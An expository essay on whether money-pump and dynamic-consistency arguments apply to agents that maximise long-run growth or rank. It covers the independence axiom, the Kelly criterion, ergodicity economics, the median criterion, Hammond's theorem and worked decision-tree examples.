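# Do money-pump and dynamic-consistency arguments apply to agents that maximise long-run growth or rank?

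## Growth, rank and the independence axiom

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total.

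An investor may care about how fast her wealth grows over decades, and a fund manager may care about his chance of finishing the year ahead of a rival fund. Both judge a plan by its possible paths, where a path is the full sequence of wealth levels that someone lives through. Critics of such rules usually try to show that anyone who departs from expected utility will, in some sequence of choices, pay for something that was available for free. Whether this argument works against agents that maximise growth or rank depends largely on the independence axiom, one of the assumptions of expected utility theory.

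### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The prizes may themselves be lotteries. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked what an agent's preferences among lotteries must be like if expected utility is to describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists four conditions, which in plain words are these:

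- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B stands between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers a chance p of A and otherwise C to the same chance of B and otherwise C, whatever C is.

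Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when its ranking of the lotteries matches their ranking by the expected value of some utility function u. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

Completeness, transitivity and continuity are enough for an agent to score lotteries consistently. Independence also requires the score to be linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from a bad prize to a good one then adds the same amount to the score whether the chance of the good prize rises from 10 to 11 per cent or from 99 to 100. The expected utility of "A with probability p, otherwise C" is p times the utility of A plus (1 − p) times the utility of C. Replacing A with B leaves the term for C unchanged, so C cannot affect the comparison.

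In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a person with reasonable-looking preferences violates the independence axiom. She prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now she may get nothing either way and the bigger prize is worth the extra risk. If the utility of $0 is zero, her first preference requires u($1m) to exceed half of u($3m). Multiplying both sides by two thirds shows that the two-in-three chance of $1 million must then have a higher expected utility than the one-in-three chance of $3 million. She prefers the opposite, so no utility function fits her preferences. She can still rank all four lotteries, but her ranking gives extra weight to certainty.

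### Decision trees, money pumps and plans

Nothing bad has happened to her so far. To find out whether anything will, decision theorists spread the choice over time and draw it as a decision tree. At each node of the tree, either the agent chooses or chance decides, and branches lead to whatever can come next. A plan is a rule, fixed at the start, for what to do at every node the agent might reach.

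A money pump is a sequence of choices, known to the agent in advance, in which an agent that follows its own preferences pays for something it could have had for free. The standard example is an agent with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson imagines a candidate who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 (A). He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C) to A because the pay is much better. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) to C because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each swap, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, so he ends with his original contract and $60 less.

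A candidate who knew what was coming would stop partway, so this simple version works only on people who treat each trade as if it were the last. A different order of offers also works on people who plan ahead. The dean first proposes that the candidate pay $20 to keep A and end the meeting. If he refuses, the dean will offer B, and if he refuses that too, C. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C over A. At the middle offer he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. His choice now is therefore between A less $20 and B. If having A rather than B is worth more than $20 to him, he pays to keep A, though he could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

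A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a woman will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it does not. A bookmaker who sells her both gains 20 cents whatever the weather. This is possible because her degrees of belief add up to 120 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that betting odds which break the axioms of probability always permit such a set of bets. By a converse theorem, odds that satisfy the axioms do not, given suitable limits on the bets allowed. An agent that maximises growth or rank can have probabilities that satisfy the axioms and still order lotteries in an unusual way, so the money pump is the more relevant threat to it.

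The woman who likes certainty has no cycle in her preferences, but she can come to prefer departing from her own plan. Consider a decision tree in which chance moves first. With probability one third she gets nothing and the game ends, and with probability two thirds she reaches a node where she may take $1 million or toss a fair coin for $3 million. At the start, planning to take the million gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, while planning to toss gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million, and she prefers the plan to toss. If she reaches the node, the branch on which she gets nothing is no longer possible, so she faces a choice between a certain $1 million and an even chance of $3 million, and she now prefers the certain million.

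Her preferences therefore lack dynamic consistency, the property that an agent who reaches a node still prefers what its plan prescribed there. The reversal also depends on separability, the assumption that an agent's preferences at a node do not depend on branches that can no longer occur. (Some authors call this consequentialism, but it is unrelated to the ethical doctrine of that name.) If she still counted the danger she has just escaped, she might go on preferring the coin.

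A chooser can go through a tree like this one in three ways. A naive chooser ignores her later changes of preference, so she plans to toss the coin but then takes the million. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and plans around it, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before his ship reached the sirens. A resolute chooser carries out the original plan regardless and tosses the coin.

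### A coin that multiplies wealth

The case for judging plans by growth usually starts from a particular gamble. A player has $100 and repeatedly flips a fair coin. Each flip multiplies her wealth by 1.5 if it lands heads or 0.6 if it lands tails. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) used this gamble in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* to contrast two kinds of average.

The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a flip. But wealth compounds, and along a path factors multiply. A head and a tail, in either order, turn $100 into $90. The quantity that adds up from one flip to the next is the logarithm of wealth, and its average change is

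½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053.

Over many flips the proportion of heads settles near one half, and wealth shrinks at about 5 per cent a flip. The growth rate is the average change per round in the logarithm of wealth, over a stated number of rounds or in the limit.

| Flips | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Chance of ending below $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 | 75% |
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 62% |
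| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 | 86% |
| 1,000 | about $1.5 × 10²³ | practically nothing | over 99.9% |

Both averages are correct. They differ because a few very lucky paths account for nearly all of the expected wealth. In a simulation of 10,000 players, Collins found a mean of $16,697 after 100 flips, with one player holding 70 per cent of all the money. After 1,000 flips the mean had fallen to $24, although the theoretical expectation by then is astronomically large. Those lucky paths had become so rare that none of the 10,000 players followed one.

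An agent who ranks plans by growth rate refuses the coin, because her growth rate is zero if she refuses and negative if she accepts. An agent who cares about rank compares plans by outperformance probability, the chance that one plan ends with more wealth than a rival plan or benchmark. She also has reason to refuse, because a player who takes all 100 flips has about a 14 per cent chance of finishing ahead of a neighbour who declines to play and keeps his $100.

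Refusing the coin is by itself consistent with expected utility theory. Collins points out that an expected-utility agent whose utility is the logarithm of wealth also refuses it, because one flip has an expected utility of 4.55 and keeping $100 has a utility of 4.61. The coin is a counterexample to the older idea that one should maximise expected money.

### Where the growth criterion comes from

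Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in the 1730s as a measure of what money is worth to its owner. The growth criterion instead comes from Kelly (1956), who in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* was looking for a practical meaning for Claude Shannon's measure of how much information a channel carries. He imagined a gambler who receives tips on a private wire before the bookmakers close. The tips are right with probability q and wrong with probability p, and the bets pay even money. To maximise expected wealth, the gambler must stake everything every time. If q is 0.6, his expected wealth after ten such bets is about six times what he started with, but the chance that he has any money left is 0.6 per cent. If he plays on indefinitely, he goes broke with probability one.

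Kelly had the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of his capital instead. The growth rate is then q log(1 + f) + p log(1 − f), which is highest at f = q − p. With tips that are right 60 per cent of the time, he bets a fifth of his money and his capital grows by about 2 per cent a bet in the long run. Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, which lets the law of large numbers apply. He was explicit that it does not measure how much the gambler values money. The advice depends on how winnings accumulate. If the gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest, Kelly wrote, he should maximise his expected winnings on each bet. Kelly also granted that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune.

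In 1960 and 1961 the mathematician Leo Breiman gave the criterion a general basis. Thorp (1971), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, drew two results from Breiman's work. The first compares an investor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth with a rival who has the same opportunities but follows an essentially different strategy, meaning that the gap between their expected logarithms grows without bound. With probability one, the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the rival's goes to infinity. The second result is that the growth maximiser has the shortest expected time to reach a wealth target, in the limit as the target grows. The first result connects growth with rank, since the growth maximiser almost surely ends up ahead of her rival, but it concerns the limit, and real investors stop after finitely many rounds.

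Ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, bases a theory of choice on growth. It calls a quantity ergodic if its expected value equals its average over a long time. For the coin above, wealth is not ergodic, but the change in log wealth is. Peters and Gell-Mann argue that an individual has only one life to average over, and so should maximise the growth of wealth over time. They don't need a utility function, but they must specify the wealth dynamics, the rule by which gains and losses accumulate. Suppose the same coin always pays 50 cents or costs 40, whatever the player's wealth. Gains now add up instead of compounding, the long-run average is a gain of 5 cents a flip, and the agent who refused the coin before should accept it. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, express this in terms of utility: the growth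 maximiser behaves like someone with linear utility under additive dynamics and logarithmic utility under multiplicative dynamics. The function that links the dynamics to utility is called the ergodicity transformation. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, use the same point to challenge the usual assumption that a person's utility function is stable, since an agent who wants the fastest growth must change functions when the dynamics change.

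### The dispute

One side holds that an agent who judges whole paths can violate independence without losing anything by it. The value of a single bet to such an agent depends on the process the bet belongs to, so its apparent utility function changes from one process to another. But because the agent chooses a plan for the entire path and carries it out, no trader can find a node at which it will pay to switch. The other side doubts that an agent can both violate independence and avoid such losses. An agent that ranks plans by the expected value of one fixed function of final wealth, as a maximiser of expected log wealth does, still satisfies independence. A theorem of the economist Peter Hammond shows that dynamic consistency and separability together imply independence, so an agent that does violate independence must give up one of them. Its defenders then have to explain why this doesn't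 expose it to a money pump. The answer may differ for a growth rate in the limit, a growth rate over ten rounds and the chance of beating a rival, because these measures can rank the same lotteries differently.

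## Checking whether a criterion over whole paths violates independence

To check a criterion against the independence axiom, begin by stating what it ranks. It may rank lotteries over final wealth, lotteries over whole paths, or plans set against a rival. Then look at how it values a mixture. Suppose the criterion assigns each lottery L a number V(L), with higher numbers for better lotteries. A mixture of A and B is a compound lottery in which a first chance event leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. The criterion is linear in the probabilities if, for all A, B and p,

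V(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p V(A) + (1 − p) V(B).

A linear criterion satisfies independence, as expected utility does, because mixing a third lottery C into both A and B adds the same amount to the value of each.

### Paths as outcomes

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem leaves open what an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem for any finite set of outcomes, provided that the agent has preferences over all the lotteries that mixing them can produce. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. That description can be a sum of money if she cares only about how much she has at the end, but it has to include the path if she also cares how she got there.

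Two flips of the coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, starting from $100, give four equally likely paths. An agent could score each path in several ways. In the table, "worst drawdown" means the largest percentage fall from an earlier peak.

| Path | Lowest wealth | Worst drawdown | Average growth per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100, $150, $225 | $100 | 0% | 0.405 |
| $100, $150, $90 | $90 | 40% | −0.053 |
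| $100, $60, $90 | $60 | 40% | −0.053 |
| $100, $60, $36 | $36 | 64% | −0.511 |
| Expected value | $71.50 | 36% | −0.053 |

Each column assigns a score to every path, so it can serve as a utility function on paths. An agent who ranks plans by the expected value of any one of these scores therefore satisfies independence over lotteries on paths. So does an agent who ranks plans by the expected logarithm of final wealth, which depends only on the path's end.

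An observer who recorded only final wealth could wrongly conclude that such an agent violates independence, because the record leaves out something the agent cares about. The two middle paths both end at $90, yet someone who cares about her lowest point prefers the one that never fell to $60. No utility function of final wealth can represent that preference.

### Past events and branches that did not happen

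"Judging the whole trajectory" can mean that the agent's preferences depend on what has already happened on her path, which independence permits. It can also mean that they depend on what would have happened on other branches if chance had gone differently, which independence forbids.

Suppose an investor scores a path by adding her final wealth to the lowest wealth she had along the way. She now has $90, and a friend offers her a fair coin toss to win $40 or lose $30. If she came down to $90 from $150, her lowest point so far is $90. Keeping her money scores 90 + 90 = 180. The bet scores 130 + 90 = 220 if she wins and 60 + 60 = 120 if she loses, which averages 170, so she declines. If she climbed to $90 from $60, keeping her money scores only 90 + 60 = 150. The bet scores 190 or 120, which averages 155, so she accepts. Losing would not lower her minimum this time, because she has already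 been down to $60. Her choice depends on her history, but in both cases she maximises the expected value of the same path score.

To test for independence, we hold her history fixed and add a coin toss before the choice. The friend makes his offer only if the coin lands heads, and she must decide before the toss what she will do in that case. If it lands tails, she gets C whatever she decided. Independence requires her decision about heads to be the same whether C is $5 or $10 million. If it changes, her preference about the bet depends on what she would get if the bet were never offered.

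*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, confuses the two meanings. It argues that an agent who maximises growth over time treats the entire trajectory, with all its branches, as a single object, and so violates independence. In one example, an agent chooses between a risky and a safe gamble that share a common component C. The essay argues that a sensible agent can take the risky gamble if C is a safety net of ten million euros, but should be more careful if C is five euros. In the independence axiom, however, the agent receives C instead of the gamble, so C cannot cover the gamble's losses. Money already in the bank can cover them, but it is then part of the outcomes of both gambles. The agent is therefore choosing between two different lotteries from the ones she faced when she was poor, and her change of mind is consistent with independence.

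A commenter on the essay raised the related objection that someone with a fixed preference for higher log wealth at the end satisfies independence, and makes the same bets as the growth maximiser in a multiplicative environment. The essay's author replied that the growth maximiser ranks outcomes together with the dynamics that produce them, and that the two agents bet differently under additive dynamics. This reply changes what the criterion is taken to rank. A sequel, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, accepts that a growth-rate rule coincides with expected utility within any fixed environment, and limits the disagreement to comparisons across environments.

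The line between past events and unrealised branches is not always sharp. In a familiar counterexample to independence, a parent with one car to give is indifferent between giving it to her son or her daughter, but would rather toss a coin for it than do either. Independence requires her to be indifferent to the toss too. *On The Independence Axiom* credits Benja Fallenstein with the reply that a parent who cares how the car was allocated should include this in the outcome, so that "the son gets the car after a fair toss" differs from "the son simply gets the car". The toss is a past event on the son's path, but it matters to the parent only because the daughter could have won.

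### Applying the linearity test

The table below applies the test to the main criteria. W is final wealth as a multiple of starting wealth and T is the number of rounds. Two rounds of the coin leave W at 2.25, 0.9 or 0.36, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Staying put leaves W at 1. In the mixture, a separate fair coin decides whether the agent plays the two rounds or stays put. A linear criterion must give the mixture a value halfway between the values of playing and staying put.

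| Criterion | Formula | Two rounds | Staying put | Mixture | Linear in probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected final wealth | E[W] | 1.1025 | 1 | 1.05125 | Yes |
| Expected log growth | E[ln W] | −0.105 | 0 | −0.053 | Yes |
| Limiting growth rate | limit of (1/T) ln W as T grows | −0.053, if play never stops | 0 | −0.053 or 0, with equal chances | Yes, if the agent averages it over paths |
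| Median final wealth | smallest m with P(W ≤ m) ≥ 1/2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Chance of beating a fixed benchmark of 1 | P(W > 1) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | Yes |
| Chance of beating a rival plan | P(W of plan A > W of plan B) | 1/4 against staying put | 0 against itself | 1/8 against staying put | No single value per plan to test |

One successful mixture does not prove that a criterion is linear, but the formulas show that the following criteria are. Expected wealth and expected log growth are both expected values of path scores. The chance of beating a fixed benchmark is also an expected value, because if a path scores 1 when it ends above the benchmark and 0 when it doesn't, the expected score is the probability of ending above. If the benchmark moves, as a stock index does, each outcome has to record the level of the index as well as the agent's wealth. The criterion is then linear over lotteries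 on these pairs.

A criterion that fails the test as written may still satisfy independence, because independence concerns how lotteries are ranked, not the particular numbers assigned to them. For example, the geometric mean of wealth, which is the exponential of E[ln W], gives the two rounds 0.9, staying put 1 and the mixture about 0.949, slightly less than the halfway value of 0.95. But its logarithm is linear in the probabilities, and, as *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* points out, ranking by the geometric mean is the same as ranking by expected log wealth. A criterion therefore satisfies independence if some increasing function of V is linear. Showing that it violates independence requires lotteries A, B and C for which the ranking itself breaks the axiom.

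The median can be convicted. For two rounds of the coin it happens to equal the geometric mean, 0.9, so on this lottery the median and expected log growth give the same advice: stay put and keep the $100. Now suppose that with probability 40 per cent the agent will receive $1,000 instead, whichever option she has chosen. If she chose to stay put, she faces a 60 per cent chance of $100 and a 40 per cent chance of $1,000, and the median is $100. If she chose to play, the chances are 15 per cent for $36, 30 per cent for $90, 15 per cent for $225 and 40 per cent for $1,000. The first two add up to only 45 per cent, so the median is $225. She now prefers to play. The possibility of a windfall has reversed her preference, even though it is the same windfall in both lotteries. (The reversal also makes her change her mind as chance unfolds.)

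The assumptions a money pump needs depend on how badly a criterion violates independence. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes several versions of the axiom. The weakest forbids only an outright reversal of preference, like the one above, and the money pump against such a reversal needs the fewest assumptions. A stronger version, which this report uses, also forbids a strict preference from turning into indifference. The median violates this requirement too. If the chance of the $1,000 rises to 60 per cent, the median is $1,000 whether or not the agent plays, so she becomes indifferent.

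A comment on *Meetup Notes*, a record of a discussion group on Ole Peters's work, proposes the median as a way to generalise the reasoning behind Kelly's rule without relying on expected utility. The commenter also objects that an agent who maximises the median is indifferent between $100 for certain and a 60 per cent chance of $100 with a 40 per cent chance of being killed. The median also violates continuity, since no mixture of $0 and $225 has a median of $100. The commenter suggests that these problems fade when the agent looks far enough ahead. This is largely right for many rounds of repeated betting, because each plan's average growth settles near a single figure and the median settles with it. But repetition does not help when one chance event before the betting starts creates a more than 50 per cent chance of receiving the same fixed sum.

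To test the limiting growth rate, the agent must first decide how to rate a mixture of plans. An endless run of the coin has a limiting rate of −0.053 and staying put has a rate of 0, but a mixture of the two has no single rate. If she uses the expected value of the rate over paths, her criterion is linear in the probabilities and so satisfies independence. She could instead use the growth rate of expected wealth, which is ln 1.05, or about 0.049, for the coin and 0 for staying put. A half-and-half mixture has the same limiting rate as the coin, rather than half of it, because the coin's expected wealth eventually far exceeds the constant wealth from staying put. This second criterion violates independence, because two plans with different rates become equally good when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third plan whose expected wealth grows faster than either's.

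The chance of beating one fixed rival, whose results do not depend on the agent's choice, is linear in the same way as the chance of beating a benchmark. But if the rival is whichever other plan is under consideration, the criterion ranks each pair of plans without assigning a value to any plan alone. These rankings can form a cycle, and then no function V can reproduce them.

### The dispute over redescribing outcomes

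One objection to treating whole paths as outcomes is that if an analyst may add detail to the description of an outcome whenever an agent seems to violate independence, no agent will ever count as violating it.

The standard case is the Allais paradox, which Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, present with an urn of 100 numbered balls and prizes in millions of francs. The first choice is between 100 for certain and a gamble that pays 500 on balls 1 to 10, nothing on ball 11 and 100 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that balls 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Maurice Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 in the first choice and the gamble in the second. This violates independence, because the two choices differ only in what balls 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those balls pay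 the same under both options. A defender of the axiom can reply that drawing ball 11 in the first choice brings nothing with regret, since the agent passed up a certain 100, while in the second it brings nothing without regret. These are different outcomes, so the axiom no longer applies to the two choices.

Baccelli and Mongin quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's complaint that once outcomes are redescribed in this way, "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky objected that, without limits on redescription, the theory becomes empty both as a guide to rational choice and as a prediction of behaviour. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows how easily redescription can empty a simpler axiom, transitivity. In the paper's example, Herb wants only a high return on his shares, yet he prefers Fiat to Renault,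 Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as two outcomes, the cycle disappears, and the same kind of redescription can remove any other cycle.

The usual reply is to limit which differences between outcomes may count. John Broome discusses Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. Under Broome's principle of individuation by justifiers, two outcomes are distinct if and only if some difference between them would justify a preference. If cowardice is such a difference, Maurice has no cycle. Herb's pairings of car makers give him no reason to prefer one Fiat investment to another, so his cycle stands. Broome also offers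 a requirement of indifference. Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that this requirement lets the analyst describe outcomes as finely as she likes but obliges the agent to be indifferent between those that differ in no relevant way. *Money-Pump Arguments* adopts a similar principle to block an easy escape from money pumps, in which the victim insists that an outcome is worse when he could have had something better for free.

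These limits give independence some content again, but they require a judgement about which preferences are rational, which many decision theorists had hoped to avoid. Filipović illustrates the problem with a variation on the Maurice example, in which Maurice says he would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a good enough reason, it is hard to see why Herb's odd feelings about cars are not, and if it isn't, we need an explanation of why cowardice is a good enough reason. Filipović concludes that axioms such as transitivity may hold only in particular domains. James Dreier proposed relying on the agent's own attitudes instead, so that Maurice is rational if he really does care about the contrast between home and mountaineering. Baccelli and Mongin think a principle based on actual preferences is the best of those proposed,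 but they doubt that it would be useful to ask an Allais chooser whether she distinguishes two kinds of zero. Mamou holds that decision theory presupposes that the description captures whatever is relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory is needed to determine when it does.

Baccelli and Mongin also find the appeal to regret incomplete. It adds regret only when ball 11 comes up, but an agent who took the certain 100 might equally regret her choice when one of balls 1 to 10 comes up, since the gamble would then have paid her 500. When they develop the idea with existing theories of regret and disappointment, it either preserves the axiom or reproduces Allais's choices, but not both.

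Paths are much safer as outcomes than descriptions that mention unrealised branches. A path contains only what happens on it, so the same path can appear in many different lotteries, and one can test whether the agent's preferences over them satisfy independence. Those preferences can still violate it, as the median shows. By contrast, the outcome "Nothing, after a 99 per cent chance of a fortune" specifies part of the lottery it came from. The theorem requires preferences over a lottery that yields this outcome for certain, and such a lottery is self-contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, where the options over which the agent must have preferences become more nonsensical as the outcomes record more about other possibilities.

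An agent who maximises the median could try this defence too, claiming that $90 is a worse outcome when the median of her lottery was $225 than when it was $90. But if every outcome includes the median of its own lottery, two lotteries with different medians have no outcome in common, and the axiom can't be used to compare them. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* sensibly suggests that anyone who adds such detail to the outcomes should restrict what counts as a difference and apply the same rule to every relevant problem. Under a rule that counts only differences in what happens along the path, maximising expected log growth satisfies independence, while maximising the median violates it.

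## Running the criterion through a decision tree

Once we know that a criterion violates independence, the second step is to follow an agent who uses it through a decision tree where chance moves first. The tree comes from the proof of Peter Hammond's theorem.

### Hammond's theorem

If an agent's preferences are complete, and are dynamically consistent and separable in every finite decision tree, then they satisfy the independence axiom. The core of the proof needs only one kind of tree. Let A, B and C be any lotteries and p any probability strictly between 0 and 1, and suppose that the agent prefers A to B. With probability p, she reaches a node where she chooses between A and B. Otherwise, she gets C.

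1. At the node, C can no longer occur. By separability she ranks A and B there as she would if nothing else had ever been possible, so she prefers A.
2. At the start, the plan to choose B gives her B with probability p and otherwise C. If she ranked this plan at least as high as the plan to choose A, she could adopt it, and at the node she would want to depart from it. Dynamic consistency rules this out.
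3. She therefore prefers a chance p of A and otherwise C to the same chance of B and otherwise C.

Such a tree exists for every A, B, C and p, so the third step is the independence axiom.

*Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond, 1988) framed the premises as conditions on behaviour, and Hammond later set them out as three axioms in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*. Under the first, the agent has something acceptable to do in every finite tree whose chance events all have positive probability. Under the second, she does at each node what she would do if the tree began there. Under the third, the lotteries she may end up with depend only on which lotteries the tree makes feasible. These axioms imply that her behaviour follows a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. If her behaviour also varies continuously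 with the probabilities, the ranking takes the expected-utility form.

Hammond's labels can be misleading. He uses "dynamic consistency" for the axiom about trees that begin at a later node, and this axiom plays the role of separability in the proof above. He uses "consequentialism" for the axiom about feasible lotteries, not for separability.

The restriction to positive probabilities matters because, if chance led to the node with probability zero, the plan for A and the plan for B would both amount to C, so both would be acceptable. The agent would then have to find both A and B acceptable at the node, whatever they were.

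The completeness that Hammond derives is weaker than it looks, because an agent who finds two options incomparable and picks one arbitrarily behaves just like an agent who is indifferent between them. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Grilo (2026) posted an AI-written summary of the 1988 paper that Hammond called very good. A commenter objected that the theorem shows only how one can represent behaviour, and Grilo agreed. This weakness doesn't matter for the median, which ranks every pair of lotteries over wealth.

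Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restated the result in terms of mistakes the agent could have foreseen. Hammond's model case, from Leonard Savage, is a man who adds a radio for $93.85 when he buys a car, although he would never pay that much for the radio if he already owned the car.

The criterion applies to every finite tree, which matters because an agent who never had to choose after a chance event could rank lotteries by the median without meeting a conflict. *Money-Pump Arguments* includes trees she might face as well as those she does, arguing that whether someone is rational should not depend on luck. Etchart (2002) objects more generally that the usual arguments that violating independence leads to dynamic inconsistency rest on implicit assumptions, and that an agent who drops those assumptions can violate independence and remain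 consistent.

*On The Independence Axiom* misstates the theorem when it says that an agent who accepts both dynamic consistency and separability but violates independence is open to a money pump. The theorem implies that no such agent exists. The victim in the essay's example pays to switch plans and then pays to switch back, so she has separable preferences but lacks dynamic consistency.

### Three ways through one tree

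An agent ranks plans by their median growth rate over a fixed number of rounds. Her growth rate rises with her final wealth, so this is the same as ranking plans by median final wealth. She starts with wealth 1. With probability 0.4 her wealth stays at 1 and nothing more happens. With probability 0.6 she reaches a node with two options. Option A doubles her wealth for certain. Option B triples it with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

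| | Median if she chooses A | Median if she chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, comparing plans | 2 | 1 |
| At the node, comparing what remains | 2 | 3 |

At the start, the plan to choose B has a 36 per cent chance of tripling her wealth and a 64 per cent chance of leaving it at 1, so its median is 1. The plan to choose A has a 60 per cent chance of doubling her wealth, so its median is 2. Once she reaches the node, she no longer faces the 40 per cent chance of gaining nothing under either plan. B now has a 60 per cent chance of tripling her wealth, so its median is 3 and she prefers it to A.

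Suppose first that she is naive and holds a contract that gives her B if she reaches the node. Before chance moves, a broker offers to swap it for a contract for A, charging 1 per cent of her wealth. The best plan she can see is to accept and keep A, which has a median of 1.98, against 1 for keeping B. If she reaches the node, the broker offers to reverse the swap for another 1 per cent. She accepts again, because at the node B less both fees has a median of 2.94, while A less one fee has a median of 1.98. She knew from the start that the second offer would come, but she did not take into account that she would accept it.

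A sophisticated agent would refuse this broker's first exchange. She foresees that she would trade back at the node, so the exchange would leave her with B less the fees, which has a median of 0.99, whereas keeping B has a median of 1.

Another broker can still profit from her foresight. Suppose she holds no contract and may choose freely at the node. She predicts that she will choose B, so she now calculates that going ahead has a median of 1. The broker offers to bind her to A for 10 per cent of her wealth. If she accepts, she ends with 1.8 with probability 0.6 and 0.9 with probability 0.4, for a median of 1.8. She pays, although she could have had A for free by choosing it at the node. She would pay any fee below half her wealth, since the median would still be above 1.

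A resolute agent plans to choose A and does so when she reaches the node, even though B has the higher median there. She pays nothing. If she had started with the contract for B, she would have paid the first broker 1 per cent for A and refused to switch back to B. That is an ordinary purchase, since it leaves her with a plan she prefers to the one she gave up.

The table shows final wealth in each case.

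| What the agent does | Node not reached (40%) | Node reached, B would win (36%) | Node reached, B would lose (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the contract for B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Naive: exchanges it twice | 0.99 | 2.94 | 0.98 |
| Resolute: chooses A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sophisticated: pays for A | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

However the chance events turn out, the naive agent ends with less than if she had kept her contract, and the sophisticated agent ends with less than if she had refused the broker and chosen A.

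### What counts as exploitation

The broker who sells A to the sophisticated agent is using the money pump for independence in *Money-Pump Arguments*. In Gustafsson's version, the agent already stands to get A if she reaches the node, and the exploiter offers to go away for a fee. If she refuses and chance leads her to the node, he will offer to exchange A for B at no charge. She could decline that exchange but would accept it, so refusing to pay now would in effect give her the plan for B. She pays because she prefers the plan for A, even after subtracting the fee.

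Gustafsson counts this as exploitation because it meets three conditions. The agent knew the whole tree in advance. She could have followed a plan of refusing every offer. Her outcome is just like the result of that plan, except that it is certain to be worse in some respect she cares about, here money. The foreknowledge condition matters because losing to someone who knows more than you is not a sign of irrationality.

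The definition leaves out some bad results. Without a broker, the sophisticated agent ends up with the plan for B, although she preferred the plan for A and it was available. She has not paid for anything, and B may leave her with more than A would have. Gustafsson requires a payment because of infinite trees. In one such tree, an agent receives an endless series of offers, each adding a little to her money, but she must return everything and pay a penalty if she accepts them all. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by accepting one more offer, even if nothing is wrong with her preferences. Missing a sure gain therefore cannot by itself show that preferences are irrational.

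The money pump for independence assumes that an agent who prefers one lottery to another would still prefer it after some small fee, that she predicts her later choices, and that she bases those choices only on the options still open to her. It does not assume that her preferences are complete or transitive. It also does not require her to trust her own judgement after a mistake, because she makes no further choices after paying.

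One might reply that the free plan was never available to her, because at the start she cannot make her later self choose A. Gustafsson grants that paying is reasonable given her preferences, but he is criticising the preferences themselves. If she did not reverse her ranking at the node, she could count on following the free plan.

*Money-Pump Arguments* discusses another way out, called self-regulation. Under this rule, an agent avoids, where she can, any option that may lead to a lottery she would not have picked in a direct choice among all the available plans. The rule doesn't help her here, because paying leads to A less the fee, refusing leads to B, and in a direct choice she would have picked A with no fee over either.

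Many writers have held that foresight does protect an agent. Rabinowicz quotes the philosopher Edward McClennen's view that a sophisticated chooser "manages to avoid being pumped", and says that he himself argued similarly in 1995. They were considering pumps like the dean's series of swaps. Rabinowicz later worked with Gustafsson on the other version, in which the dean asks for his fee at the start.

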